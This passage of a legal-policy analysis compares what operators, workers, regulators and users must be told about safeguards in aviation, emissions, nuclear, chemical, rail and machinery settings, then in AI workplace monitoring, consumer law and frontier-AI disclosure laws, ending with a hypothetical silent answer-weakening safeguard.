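The airline loses little useful information by hiding the names, because most of it is in the totals. If one crew descends too fast, the crew may have made a mistake. If dozens do so at the same airport, the approach procedure or the instructions from air traffic control may need to change. According to the FAA's guidance, combined data have been more useful than details of single flights for finding the causes of such problems.

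The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* calls for a written procedure signed by the airline's managers and representatives of the crew. It should specify which jobs carry access to the flight data, how long the airline keeps the data, and when a pilot may need retraining, which must not be used as punishment. It should also define when the airline can withdraw confidentiality because of gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern, so that pilots know these exceptions in advance. Data needed for an accident investigation may fall outside the procedure.

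These programmes are voluntary in the United States, where the FAA still lists its 2004 guidance as active. In the European Union they are compulsory for airlines flying aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 27,000 kg. That threshold covers every Boeing 737 but not the ATR 72, a regional aircraft that can carry about 70 people. The EU rule, as quoted by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, requires the system to be "non-punitive" and to protect the source of the data.

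The gatekeeper could abuse the position too, by leaking a name or protecting a friend. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) describes changes under which an airline's internal compliance checks should also cover the procedure for protecting crew identity, and the airline should share the programme's results with its crews. The changes are non-binding standards that airlines can use to show compliance, and they apply from 1 January 2028, according to EASA's *Enhanced implementation of flight data monitoring (FDM) programmes* (2025).

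No gatekeeper can fully protect anonymity in a small group. If a report mentions a hard landing at a remote airport in May, and only two captains flew there that month, their manager has a one-in-two chance of guessing which captain it was. To hide the captain's identity, the airline would have to combine several months or airports, losing some of the detail that made the report useful.

### Vehicle emissions

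American car makers must tell the regulator about every function that alters a vehicle's emission controls. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution*, in the version current in July 2026, calls such a function an auxiliary emission control device, which means any element of design, including software, that senses something such as temperature or speed in order to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls.

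Many of these devices are legitimate, such as those that briefly reduce some controls to protect the engine from damage. But a device is an illegal "defeat device" if it makes the controls less effective in conditions drivers can expect in normal use. There are exceptions for starting the engine, protecting the vehicle from damage or accident, some needs of emergency vehicles, and conditions that the official tests already substantially include.

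A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new model. Its application must list every auxiliary device, what each one senses and controls, and why it is there. If a device makes the emission controls less effective, the manufacturer must justify the reduction in detail and explain why the device is not a defeat device.

The list helps enforcement, because it is much easier to check whether a manufacturer declared a piece of software than to prove that the software exists to cheat. In its *Notice of Violation* to Fiat Chrysler in January 2017, the EPA identified eight undeclared devices. It concluded that the vehicles did not match the specifications in the applications, so selling them was a violation whether or not any of the eight was a defeat device. The public learned less than the company did, because the EPA described the devices in a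 confidential attachment in case Fiat Chrysler claimed the details as business secrets.

#### Volkswagen

Volkswagen breached both the duty to declare and the ban on defeat devices. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests and ran the full emission controls only during them. On the road, some vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

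Volkswagen's software could easily detect official tests because they follow a fixed pattern of speeds. ScienceBlog reported that in the larger, 3-litre engines, the software changed settings exactly one second after the opening phases of the standard test ended, and emissions then rose to as much as nine times the limit. Volkswagen had failed to "disclose, describe and justify" the software in its applications.

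The cars passed every official test, so the discovery came from outside the certification process. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions on ordinary roads. Their results led the EPA and California's regulator to investigate, EHS Today reported. Meanwhile, Volkswagen kept certifying each year's models. Volkswagen engineer James Liang later admitted that he and others had hidden the device from regulators, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

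In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The charges included conspiring to mislead regulators and customers, and destroying documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

A duty to declare works only if someone can catch a false declaration. The regulations let the EPA test a vehicle in any conditions that drivers might reasonably meet. In September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices. An EPA official told reporters that manufacturers did not need to know what the new tests were. Like the tram inspectors, the agency announced its checks but kept the details secret, so manufacturers could not write software to recognise them.

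### Nuclear power

A nuclear plant has both sorts of safeguard, automatic systems that act on the reactor and defences against attackers. Control-room operators must know the automatic systems well. Before licensing them, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines them on how the plant's control and safety systems work, including their automatic features, their interlocks (devices that block an action in unsafe conditions) and the ways they can fail.

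The same operator may know very little about how the guards would respond to an attack. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC restrict "Safeguards Information", which is unclassified but sensitive detail about a plant's protection against theft and sabotage, such as security plans and alarm layouts. People can see it only if they pass a background check and have a need to know, meaning their work requires that particular information. A senior engineer with no security role does not qualify by rank. The Act also requires the NRC to apply only the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public and national security.

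The NRC must evaluate whether each plant's hidden security plans work at least once every three years. The evaluation includes a "force-on-force" exercise, in which a mock attacking team with simulated weapons tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor. NRC inspectors watch the exercise and see the detailed results, and the plant has to correct any defects. Congress receives a yearly report in a classified and an unclassified version. The unclassified version, which is public, gives overall results without the details of any plant's weaknesses, so people living nearby can't find out exactly how their own plant's guards performed.

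A case from 2004 suggests that the honesty of mock attacks on nuclear plants needs checking too. The nuclear industry hired the security company Wackenhut to manage the mock attackers, although Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of American nuclear plants, so it was helping to test its own work. The following year Congress required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reduce conflicts of interest in the exercises.

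The other episode was at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee that the Department of Energy, not the NRC, oversees. The department's inspector general reported in 2004 that guards had seen simulations of the planned attacks before an exercise the previous summer, and concluded that the results were unreliable. Outsiders could not have noticed this, because only people with access, such as the inspector general, could see the scenarios and detailed results. The inspector general also had no stake in the guards passing.

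These NRC regulations may change soon. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to complete a wholesale revision of its rules by November 2026, and this section describes the rules before that revision. The evaluations held every three years are less likely to change because Congress required them in a statute, which the NRC cannot rewrite.

### Chemical plants

Workers at American chemical plants have a right to help examine the dangers they work with, as well as to read about them. This right comes from the process safety management standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) introduced in 1992 for plants that hold large amounts of certain toxic, reactive or flammable chemicals.

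Under the standard, an employer must study what could go wrong in each process, using a team that includes at least one employee with experience of that process. The employer must consult workers and their representatives about the study and let them see the result. Workers and their representatives must also have access to the other safety information the employer has to compile, which covers interlocks and systems for detecting leaks or suppressing fires. Written operating procedures must describe the safety systems and what they do.

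Suppose an interlock closes a valve whenever a tank gets too hot. When the valve closes, a worker who knows about the interlock will check the tank's temperature first, but one who has never heard of it may think the valve has jammed and try to force it open. Workers may also know things the designers do not, such as that the temperature sensor gives false readings on cold mornings.

These rights apply even to trade secrets. Employers must give the people who compile the safety information, study the hazards, write the procedures, plan for emergencies and investigate accidents whatever information they need, including trade secrets. The employer can ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Other employees and their representatives can also obtain trade secrets in the safety documents, but the procedure is stricter, and they may have to explain in writing why they need them.

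If a doctor or nurse treating a patient in an emergency needs to know exactly what a chemical is, the manufacturer must tell them immediately. It can ask for a signed confidentiality agreement afterwards, which protects the secret from competitors without delaying treatment.

The public gets partial access to a plant's estimates of how far a worst-case release could spread. These estimates would help people who live nearby, but also terrorists choosing a target. Under federal rules from 2000, anyone can read the estimates for up to ten plants a month in a government reading room and take notes, but not make copies. The rules let residents learn about a nearby plant while making it slow and conspicuous for anyone to rank every plant in the country.

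### Locomotive cabs

In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. The NTSB recommended cameras inside locomotive cabs, and Congress required them on passenger railways in 2015. The Federal Railroad Administration's rule of October 2023 gives these railways until October 2027 to fit inward- and outward-facing cameras in the leading locomotives of commuter and intercity trains.

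The railway has to record the cameras' presence on an inspection form in the cab, so they are not covert, and it may not place one where it can film the toilet. It may use the recordings to investigate accidents and to check whether crews follow the rules, but not to retaliate against an employee. If it uses them for routine checks, it must choose crews at random by neutral criteria, so a manager can't single out a driver she dislikes. Drivers know that they are being filmed and that someone may watch the recordings, but not which journeys will be checked.

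Random selection protects train drivers less than the flight data gatekeeper protects pilots. A railway manager who reviews a recording can see who is driving and can discipline that driver for breaking a rule, whereas an airline analyst sees only the event. Part of the reason may be technical, since it is easier to remove a name from a table of altitudes than to remove a face from a video that must still show whether the driver was looking at a phone.

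The 2023 rule does not require freight railways to install cameras, though many had done so voluntarily. How much their crews learn about the use of recordings therefore depends more on company policy and union agreements.

### Machinery

European machinery law requires manufacturers to deal with hazards in a set order. They must first design out a danger if they can, then add guards or other protective measures against what remains, and finally tell users about any remaining risk. A manufacturer therefore can't leave a blade exposed and rely on a warning label.

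The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 and Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces it on 20 January 2027, both require a machine's instructions to explain the remaining risks and the precautions users should take, including any protective equipment. Both also require emergency stop controls to be clearly identifiable, visible and quick to reach, so that someone caught in the machine can use them.

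The new regulation adds a requirement that machines be able to identify the software they need to operate safely, in an easily accessible form, and collect evidence of changes to that software, legitimate or not. If a machine can change its own behaviour and works with some autonomy, the manufacturer must also, where relevant, design it to show operators what it is going to do and why. For example, a warehouse robot might project an arrow on the floor before it turns.

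A manufacturer need not publish the code of its safety software, but a national authority can demand the code or its logic if it needs them to check that the machine complies. The authority can also ask for records of safety software versions, which the machine must keep for five years after each upload. If software makes safety decisions, the regulation requires a record of them to be kept for a year. A factory worker can therefore learn that a robot stops when someone comes too close, but only the authority can demand to see how the robot's software identifies a person.

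### How well the pattern holds

Across these industries, the law usually gives people at the controls the information they need to operate equipment and respond when it fails. It allows more secrecy about defences against attackers, who could use the details to get past them. Even then, the existence of the defence is generally public, which makes its details what Pozen calls a shallow secret. For example, it is public knowledge that nuclear plants hold mock attacks and that the EPA runs tests of its own choosing.

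American airlines do not tell passengers where an armed officer is sitting, but federal rules require them to tell the captain. A captain who hears a struggle in the cabin needs to know whether the person holding a gun is an officer. The fact that a safeguard defends against attack therefore does not by itself justify hiding it from the person in charge of the equipment.

Emission controls fit this pattern less well. The driver controls the car, but the manufacturer sends the full list of devices to the EPA and not to the driver. This is defensible for most of them, since drivers do not have to respond when software adjusts the flow of exhaust gas, and people outside the car suffer most of the harm from excess emissions. But Volkswagen's secret also affected its customers, who had bought what its advertising called "clean diesel". The pattern holds better for functions that a person may have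 to notice, correct or override than for a machine's functions in general.

Some safeguards monitor staff rather than control equipment or stop attackers. A camera in a train cab, for example, can catch a driver reading a text message. Lawmakers have generally told staff about such monitoring and limited how employers can use it, but the limits vary considerably. Nuclear plants are stricter than most workplaces. People who want unescorted access must consent to a background investigation, and staff learn to report colleagues' worrying behaviour. They know about this scrutiny, although the plant hides some of its defences from them in case one of them is planning sabotage.

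In the chemical industry, regulators cannot always see the security plans that companies keep from the public. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security could require high-risk chemical plants to submit their security plans and could inspect the plants, while keeping the details from the public. When Congress let that programme lapse in July 2023, the department lost the power to demand the plans, though the plants could still keep them secret.

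Telling the regulator is also a poor substitute for telling the person at the controls. The FAA knew about MCAS when the pilots did not. A regulator can review a design over several years, but the pilots must respond when a sensor fails in flight. The regulator can also misjudge what pilots need to know, and pilots who have never heard of a system cannot object when it is left out of the manual.

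The table compares the main rules. All are American except where it says otherwise.

| Industry | Who must be told what | What may stay secret | Who checks the secret part | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | Pilots: how uncommanded systems work and what to do if they fail. FAA: designs, failures and safety assessments | Detailed design data, from pilots and the public | FAA | Statute in force; FAA still using interim guidance in March 2026 |
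| Flight data | Pilots: that the airline records them and who may see the data | A pilot's identity, from most managers and the regulator | Gatekeeper; in the EU, also the airline's compliance staff from 2028 | Voluntary in the US; compulsory in the EU for larger aeroplanes |
| Vehicle emissions | EPA: every device that alters emission controls, with reasons | Business secrets, from the public; the EPA's own special tests, from manufacturers | EPA, through its own testing | In force |
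| Nuclear power | Control-room operators: automatic safety systems. NRC: security plans and exercise results | Security details, from anyone without a need to know | NRC, with reports to Congress | Evaluations required by statute; detailed rules under revision |
| Chemical plants | Workers: hazard studies, safety systems and procedures | Trade secrets, subject to confidentiality agreements; security plans | OSHA for process safety; no federal security programme after the 2023 lapse | Process safety standard in force since 1992 |
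| Passenger locomotives | Crews: that there are recorders in the cab | Which journeys the railway will review | Federal Railroad Administration | Cameras due by October 2027 |
| Machinery (EU) | Users: protective measures, remaining risks and precautions | Safety software code, from users | National authorities, on request | 2006 directive applies until the new regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027 |

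## What must workers and users be told about safeguards on AI?

Workers have stronger rights than users to be told about safeguards on AI. In Europe, an employer must normally tell staff about monitoring before it starts, and may monitor them secretly only for a short time and when it suspects serious misconduct. No general rule in the EU or the United States requires a company to tell a user that a safeguard has weakened or rerouted an answer. Developers of the most capable models must publish how they manage extreme risks, but users learn little from this about any single answer.

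### When can an employer monitor people in secret?

#### Bărbulescu v. Romania

In 2007 a Romanian company dismissed Bogdan Bărbulescu for sending private messages at work. He knew this was against the rules, and had signed a notice saying the company had dismissed a colleague for breaking them. When managers asked about his Yahoo Messenger account, he said he used it only for work. Fifty minutes later they showed him a 45-page transcript of his conversations with his brother and his fiancée.

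Bărbulescu lost in the Romanian courts but won at the European Court of Human Rights in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). The court's press release, *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017), gives the vote as eleven to six. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states rather than companies, so the judges asked whether Romania's courts had properly protected his private life and correspondence. Those courts had treated the ban on private messages as a warning about monitoring, but an employee can know that he shouldn't write to his fiancée from the office without knowing that his manager is reading his messages.

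The judgment lists six matters that national courts should consider:

- whether the employer told the employee that it might monitor messages, and that it was doing so, normally in advance and in clear terms;
- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier if it reads content;
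- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its declared purpose;
- what protection the employee had against abuse, above all that the employer could not open messages without having warned that it might.

Employees must also be able to take the matter to a court.

The Romanian courts had cited the risks of damage to computer systems, liability for illegal acts online and leaks of trade secrets as reasons for the monitoring. The European judges called these risks theoretical, because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu exposed the company to any of them. A company that logs what its staff write to AI agents would probably give the same three reasons. Such general reasons may well justify recording who used an agent and when, but they are a much weaker justification for letting a manager read the conversations.

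#### López Ribalda v. Spain

Two years later the same court accepted hidden cameras. A Spanish supermarket had been losing stock for months, and its manager suspected theft. He told staff about the visible cameras he installed at the entrances and exits, but not about the hidden ones he pointed at the tills. After ten days he had identified the employees responsible and stopped filming. The company dismissed them, and five took their case to the court in Strasbourg.

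In January 2018 a smaller panel found for the workers, reasoning that the employer could have protected itself while giving staff at least a general notice. The Grand Chamber reversed this in October 2019 by fourteen votes to three. It reasoned that the size of the losses suggested several people were stealing, so warning any member of staff might have made it harder to catch them (the judgment is on BAILII). The tills were in an area open to the public, where people expect less privacy than in an office and far less than in a changing room. Only the manager, the company's lawyer and a union representative watched the recordings before the workers learned of them.

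The ruling is narrower than headlines about "legal hidden cameras" suggest. The judges said that "the slightest suspicion" of wrongdoing would not be enough to justify hidden cameras, and that only an overriding public or private interest could excuse the lack of notice. Spanish law required notice. The workers could have complained to the data protection agency, which could fine the supermarket, but they chose not to. The court decided that Spain's judges could uphold the dismissals, not that the supermarket had obeyed Spanish data protection law.

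National law may also be stricter. In the court's survey of the EU's then 28 members, 21 had specific rules on workplace cameras, and most of those banned covert filming. Germany and the United Kingdom were among the exceptions, allowing it on suspicion of a crime or serious misconduct.

#### Applying the rulings to AI

Suppose a bank suspects someone in a team of eight of using an AI agent to copy customer records. The bank has a good case for secretly reviewing that team's agent logs for two weeks if a warning would make the thief stop, only two investigators see the logs, and they use them for nothing else. Its case is weaker than the supermarket's in one respect, because the logs contain written messages and *Bărbulescu* is especially strict about monitoring content. The bank can address this by telling all staff, long before any investigation, that it may read agent logs when it suspects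 serious misconduct. This would not reveal which team the bank is investigating or when.

A permanent program that secretly reads every employee's conversations with AI, in case somebody misbehaves, would fail on nearly all six points. The bank would be acting without a particular suspicion or an end date, and it would be reading content when counting unusually large file transfers might have been enough.

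### What EU law requires employers to announce

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation that collects personal data from someone must tell them at the time who is collecting it, why, on what legal basis and for how long. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to ticket inspectors in Stockholm who wear body cameras. The judges reasoned that hidden surveillance would become too easy if the transport company could inform passengers afterwards. A sign or short notice can give the essential information, with the rest available elsewhere.

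National law can restrict the duty to inform people for purposes such as detecting crime, but employers who rely on an exception have to prepare for it. In 2023, after thefts from its storerooms, the Paris department store La Samaritaine hid cameras with microphones there, disguised as smoke detectors. Staff found them within weeks. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the store €100,000 in 2025. It accepted that secret cameras can be lawful in exceptional circumstances, but found that the store had not assessed the intrusion beforehand or documented that the cameras were temporary, and had recorded private conversations.

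Employees can also ask for a copy of the data their employer holds about them. Someone who suspects a covert monitor can ask what it recorded, although the employer may withhold parts that would expose other people.

#### The AI Act

*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to a "high-risk" AI system before using it at work. High-risk systems include those meant to choose job applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, or monitor and evaluate how people work.

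This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for most workplace systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws. Trouble writing technical standards partly caused the delay, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer that installs a monitoring system in November 2027 may never have to tell workers about it under the AI Act, even someone it hires in 2031. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The GDPR fills much of this gap because it already requires notice of the monitoring, whether or not AI does it.

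Many safeguards on AI will fall outside the duty. A program that blocks an agent from deleting a database, for example, controls the agent. If the employer starts using the program's records to judge the people who instruct the agent, the program is probably a high-risk system, because it is now used to evaluate workers. The law firm Freshfields points out that the AI Act has no such duty for lower-risk systems, and thinks it unclear whether the duty for high-risk ones applies independently of other laws on informing and consulting workers. *Recital 92*, part of the Act's introductory text, suggests that it does, since it describes the notice as still necessary where those laws do not apply.

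Workers gain only a right to know that the system exists. *Regulating AI in the Workplace*, an academic critique, objects that the Act lets the industry assess itself and gives workers and their representatives no power to regulate. The criticism fits this duty, which an employer can meet with one email. Some countries go further, and the Act allows them to keep laws that favour workers, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

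#### Platform work

Couriers and drivers who get their jobs through an app have the most detailed rights. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a platform must tell them which automated systems monitor them, what data and actions those systems track, why, and who receives the data. It must tell them this by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. If a system restricts or suspends someone's account, the platform must give that person written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

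The directive also bans platforms from collecting data on private conversations or emotional states, even if they give notice. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law. The directive covers only platform work, so a warehouse worker managed with similar software has to rely on the GDPR and, eventually, the AI Act.

### Notice at work in the United States

No federal law gives American employees a general right to know that their employer is monitoring them. A New York law, in force since May 2022, requires private employers who monitor phone calls, email or internet use to tell new employees in writing, have them acknowledge it, and post a notice where staff can see it. Prompts an employee types into an online AI service seem to count as internet use.

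The notice can be very general. It has to say that an employer may monitor any communication "at any and all times and by any lawful means". An employee who signs it on her first day has been told she may be monitored, but she doesn't know whether anyone reads her messages, or that a new program began scanning them last week. The penalties are small, at $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The law exempts routine processes that manage or protect a computer system, such as spam filters, if they don't target a particular person.

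Connecticut has had a similar law since the 1990s, with an exception much like the one in *López Ribalda*. An employer may monitor without notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe that employees are breaking the law, violating someone's legal rights or creating a hostile workplace, and if monitoring may produce evidence of the misconduct. Unlike the European court, Connecticut's legislators did not require the employer to limit the monitoring in time or place.

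In 2025, California's legislature passed a broader proposal, the "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 7), which would have required employers to give written notice before using automated systems for decisions about jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that it would require notices even for innocuous tools. A separate bill to restrict workplace surveillance, AB 1331, stalled in the state Senate. SB 7's sponsor introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026.

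Californians will still get some of the protections in SB 7, because the state's privacy agency wrote its own regulations. From January 2027, larger businesses that let automated technology make significant decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal must notify people first. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would help someone evade security measures. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in such decisions.

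These laws cover decisions, so they do little for an employee whose conversations with an AI agent are merely stored. She learns about the log only if her state has a monitoring law like New York's, a privacy law like California's covers her employer, or her employer chooses to tell her.

### What users must be told

#### The AI Act's transparency duties

Article 50 sounds like the part of the AI Act most likely to help users. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* lists its four duties. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, mark AI-generated content, tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data, and label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and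 deployers* (2026) explains that the purpose is to help people recognise AI.

None of this covers answers that are weakened or rerouted to another model. Someone who opens ChatGPT knows that she is talking to an AI, but the Act does not entitle her to know which model is answering.

The Act's duty to tell people about emotion recognition comes closest to covering OpenAI's router, which looks for signs of distress. But the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and typed words are not biometric data. If a voice assistant detected distress in a user's trembling voice and switched models, its operator would probably have to tell users that it analyses their emotions. Even then, the operator could tell them once, in general terms, without announcing each switch.

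People affected by a decision are entitled to slightly more information. From December 2027, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to help make decisions about a person, such as whether to lend her money, must tell her that it does. It does not have to tell her if a second program overruled that system.

#### Consumer protection law

Under consumer law, by contrast, a company can commit a breach by staying silent if its silence makes its other statements misleading. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to her choice. Accurate fine print does not necessarily make up for a misleading headline. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices similarly forbid traders from leaving out important information or presenting it so obscurely that the average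 consumer would miss it.

EU consumers also have rights when a digital service falls short of what they could reasonably expect. A trader may supply a service below that standard only if it specifically told the consumer about the shortfall and she separately agreed to it when she signed up. A company that later makes a service noticeably worse must warn her in advance, and she can normally cancel. These rules could apply to a chatbot that gives poor answers without telling the user, but a consumer can invoke them only if she discovers that the answers are worse.

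Customers have had some success with claims about overstated AI. Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million over claims that it had marketed the iPhone 16 using AI features that were not ready, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026). Apple admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the claims were true. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accused of Misleading Users Over Soaring AI Costs in New Lawsuit* describes a class action by a subscriber to Claude's $100 and $200 plans, who says they provide less use than Anthropic advertised. In both cases customers could compare an advertisement with what they received, which they cannot do when a safeguard intervenes without their being told.

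#### Rules on safeguards for vulnerable users

One California law requires companies to publish a specific safeguard. Since January 2026, operators of "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs, must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and publish its details on their websites. The definition is loose enough that it may include general assistants such as ChatGPT. The operator must refer these users to a crisis service. Users will see that referral, but a company could still switch models without saying so in the conversation.

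#### The rule for social networks

Since February 2024, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required social networks and other services that host users' content to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict a post or account. This applies when a service removes a post, makes a post harder to find or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its rules. The statement must include the facts relied on, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it. The requirement doesn't cover bulk commercial spam.

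A court has already applied the rule to an undisclosed restriction. X reduced the visibility of an account belonging to Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral student, without telling him. He noticed and sued, and in July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X had broken the Act by failing to explain itself properly. X said its automated system had made a mistake.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act protects content that users supply, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot's answers, which come from the operator. If a social network secretly hides a user's post about chip design, it must tell her why. The Act doesn't require the same of an AI company that secretly weakens its answer to her question about chip design. Lawmakers wrote the Act with posts and shops in mind, and published it a month before ChatGPT appeared.

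Large platforms send millions of individual notices, so notifying each user is practical even at that scale. But the statement of reasons in each notice also gives spammers and propagandists information about what the platform allows. EU lawmakers accepted that drawback for posts, except bulk spam, but have not yet made the same choice for AI services.

### What AI developers must publish

#### California

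California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places the most requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, apply safeguards against them and check that the safeguards are adequate. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

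All frontier developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, stating its intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. The larger developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. In Pozen's terms, a note such as "description of a biology filter removed for public safety" leaves a shallow secret instead of a deep one. But the exception for those concerns could let a developer withhold even the note, by arguing that it would help an attacker.

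Nobody outside the company automatically receives the unredacted version. Developers report serious safety incidents to a state emergency agency and send it separate, confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk.

#### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for a developer's safety protocol with almost nothing redacted. Amendments agreed with Hochul made the law similar to California's, including its rules on frameworks and redactions. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual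 15 days, and sets up an office in its financial regulator to supervise developers.

The change weakened the check on redactions. The earlier version would have let an official compare the public text with the full one and object that a "public safety" redaction was hiding something merely embarrassing, but under the California model an official first needs a reason to investigate.

#### The European Union

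Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies disclose more to regulators than to the public. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories with the most capable models give their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Each report covers the model's safeguards, how well they work and how they might fail.

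Signatories promise to publish only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove anything that would undermine a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Act itself requires developers to explain a model's capabilities and limits to companies that build products on it, subject to protection for trade secrets.

The July 2026 amendments made the AI Office the only supervisor, with some exceptions, of services that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT and the Claude apps. Its inspectors can enter offices, copy data and question staff, and it can fine a company for misleading replies to its questions. The AI Office could therefore require an operator to show it a filter that sits outside the model, even if the operator's report on the model never mentioned the filter. But these powers exist to enforce the duties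 in the AI Act, which do not include telling users when the filter acts.

| Rule | What the public gets | What developers may withhold | Who gets the full version | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | In force |
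| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Nobody automatically, as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | AI Office | Voluntary; AI Office able to fine for breaches of the Act since August 2026 |

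### One silent intervention under these rules

Suppose that in January 2027 a company releases a model with the same silent safeguard that Claude Fable 5 had at its launch. Like Anthropic, the company discloses the safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page technical document but not in the launch announcement.

| Duty | Result |
|---|---|
| California and New York: report on a new model | Probably met, because the document states the restriction |
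| EU code: report to the AI Office | Met if the company also describes the safeguard there |
| AI Act: information for companies that build on the model | Arguable |
| Consumer law in the US and EU | Possible breach |
| GDPR: notice of how the company uses personal data | Met if the privacy notice covers the screening of requests |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Untouched |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Untouched |
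| Workplace notice laws | Untouched |

California requires developers to publish the report on a new model "clearly and conspicuously". The more natural reading is that people must be able to find the report, which a link on the launch page achieves, although a critic could say that nothing on page 13 of 319 is conspicuous. The law doesn't rank the report's contents or limit their length, so a company can comply while almost nobody reads the relevant paragraph. If the company had left out that paragraph, which disclosed a restriction on use, it would have been much easier to argue that it had broken the law.

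The rule against false statements would be a weak basis for a case. It covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, and a filter that holds back rival developers is only indirectly related to either. The company could also cite its own document, which in Anthropic's case is the system card, as evidence that it had told the truth. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, criticises the covert safeguard and suggests that the card makes its claims look easier to verify than they are. A company can publish a document with that fault and still satisfy the statute.

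The duty to inform companies that build on the model is harder to judge. A firm that sells a coding assistant to machine-learning engineers needs to know that the underlying model will underperform on some of the engineers' work. The firm would learn this in outline from the technical document, but not in enough detail to warn its own customers which tasks to avoid.

The best argument against Anthropic comes from consumer law, because an announcement that promises notices, as Anthropic's did, implies that users will hear about every restriction. On the day Fable launched, Anthropic's head of product management told Goldman that the model performed 10 to 20 points better than its previous model and other leading ones. Customers whose answers Anthropic deliberately weakened did not get that performance, and page 13 may be too obscure to correct the impression.

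But the claim would be hard to win. Most consumers never ask for help with training a frontier model, so a court might find that the omission did not affect their decision to subscribe. The money at stake would also be small. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, a subscriber who pays $20 a month loses about 0.6 cents a month, and ten million subscribers together lose $60,000 a month.

If an AI laboratory pays $1 million a year and gets weakened answers to three in ten of its requests, it loses far more, about $300,000 worth of service. But it isn't a consumer under EU law, so it would have to sue under its contract or, in some American states, under wider business laws. If it was building a competing model, it would have to admit in court that it had broken the company's terms of service. A university group given weakened answers by mistake wouldn't have this problem, but it would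 need to prove which answers the company had weakened, and only the company has those records.

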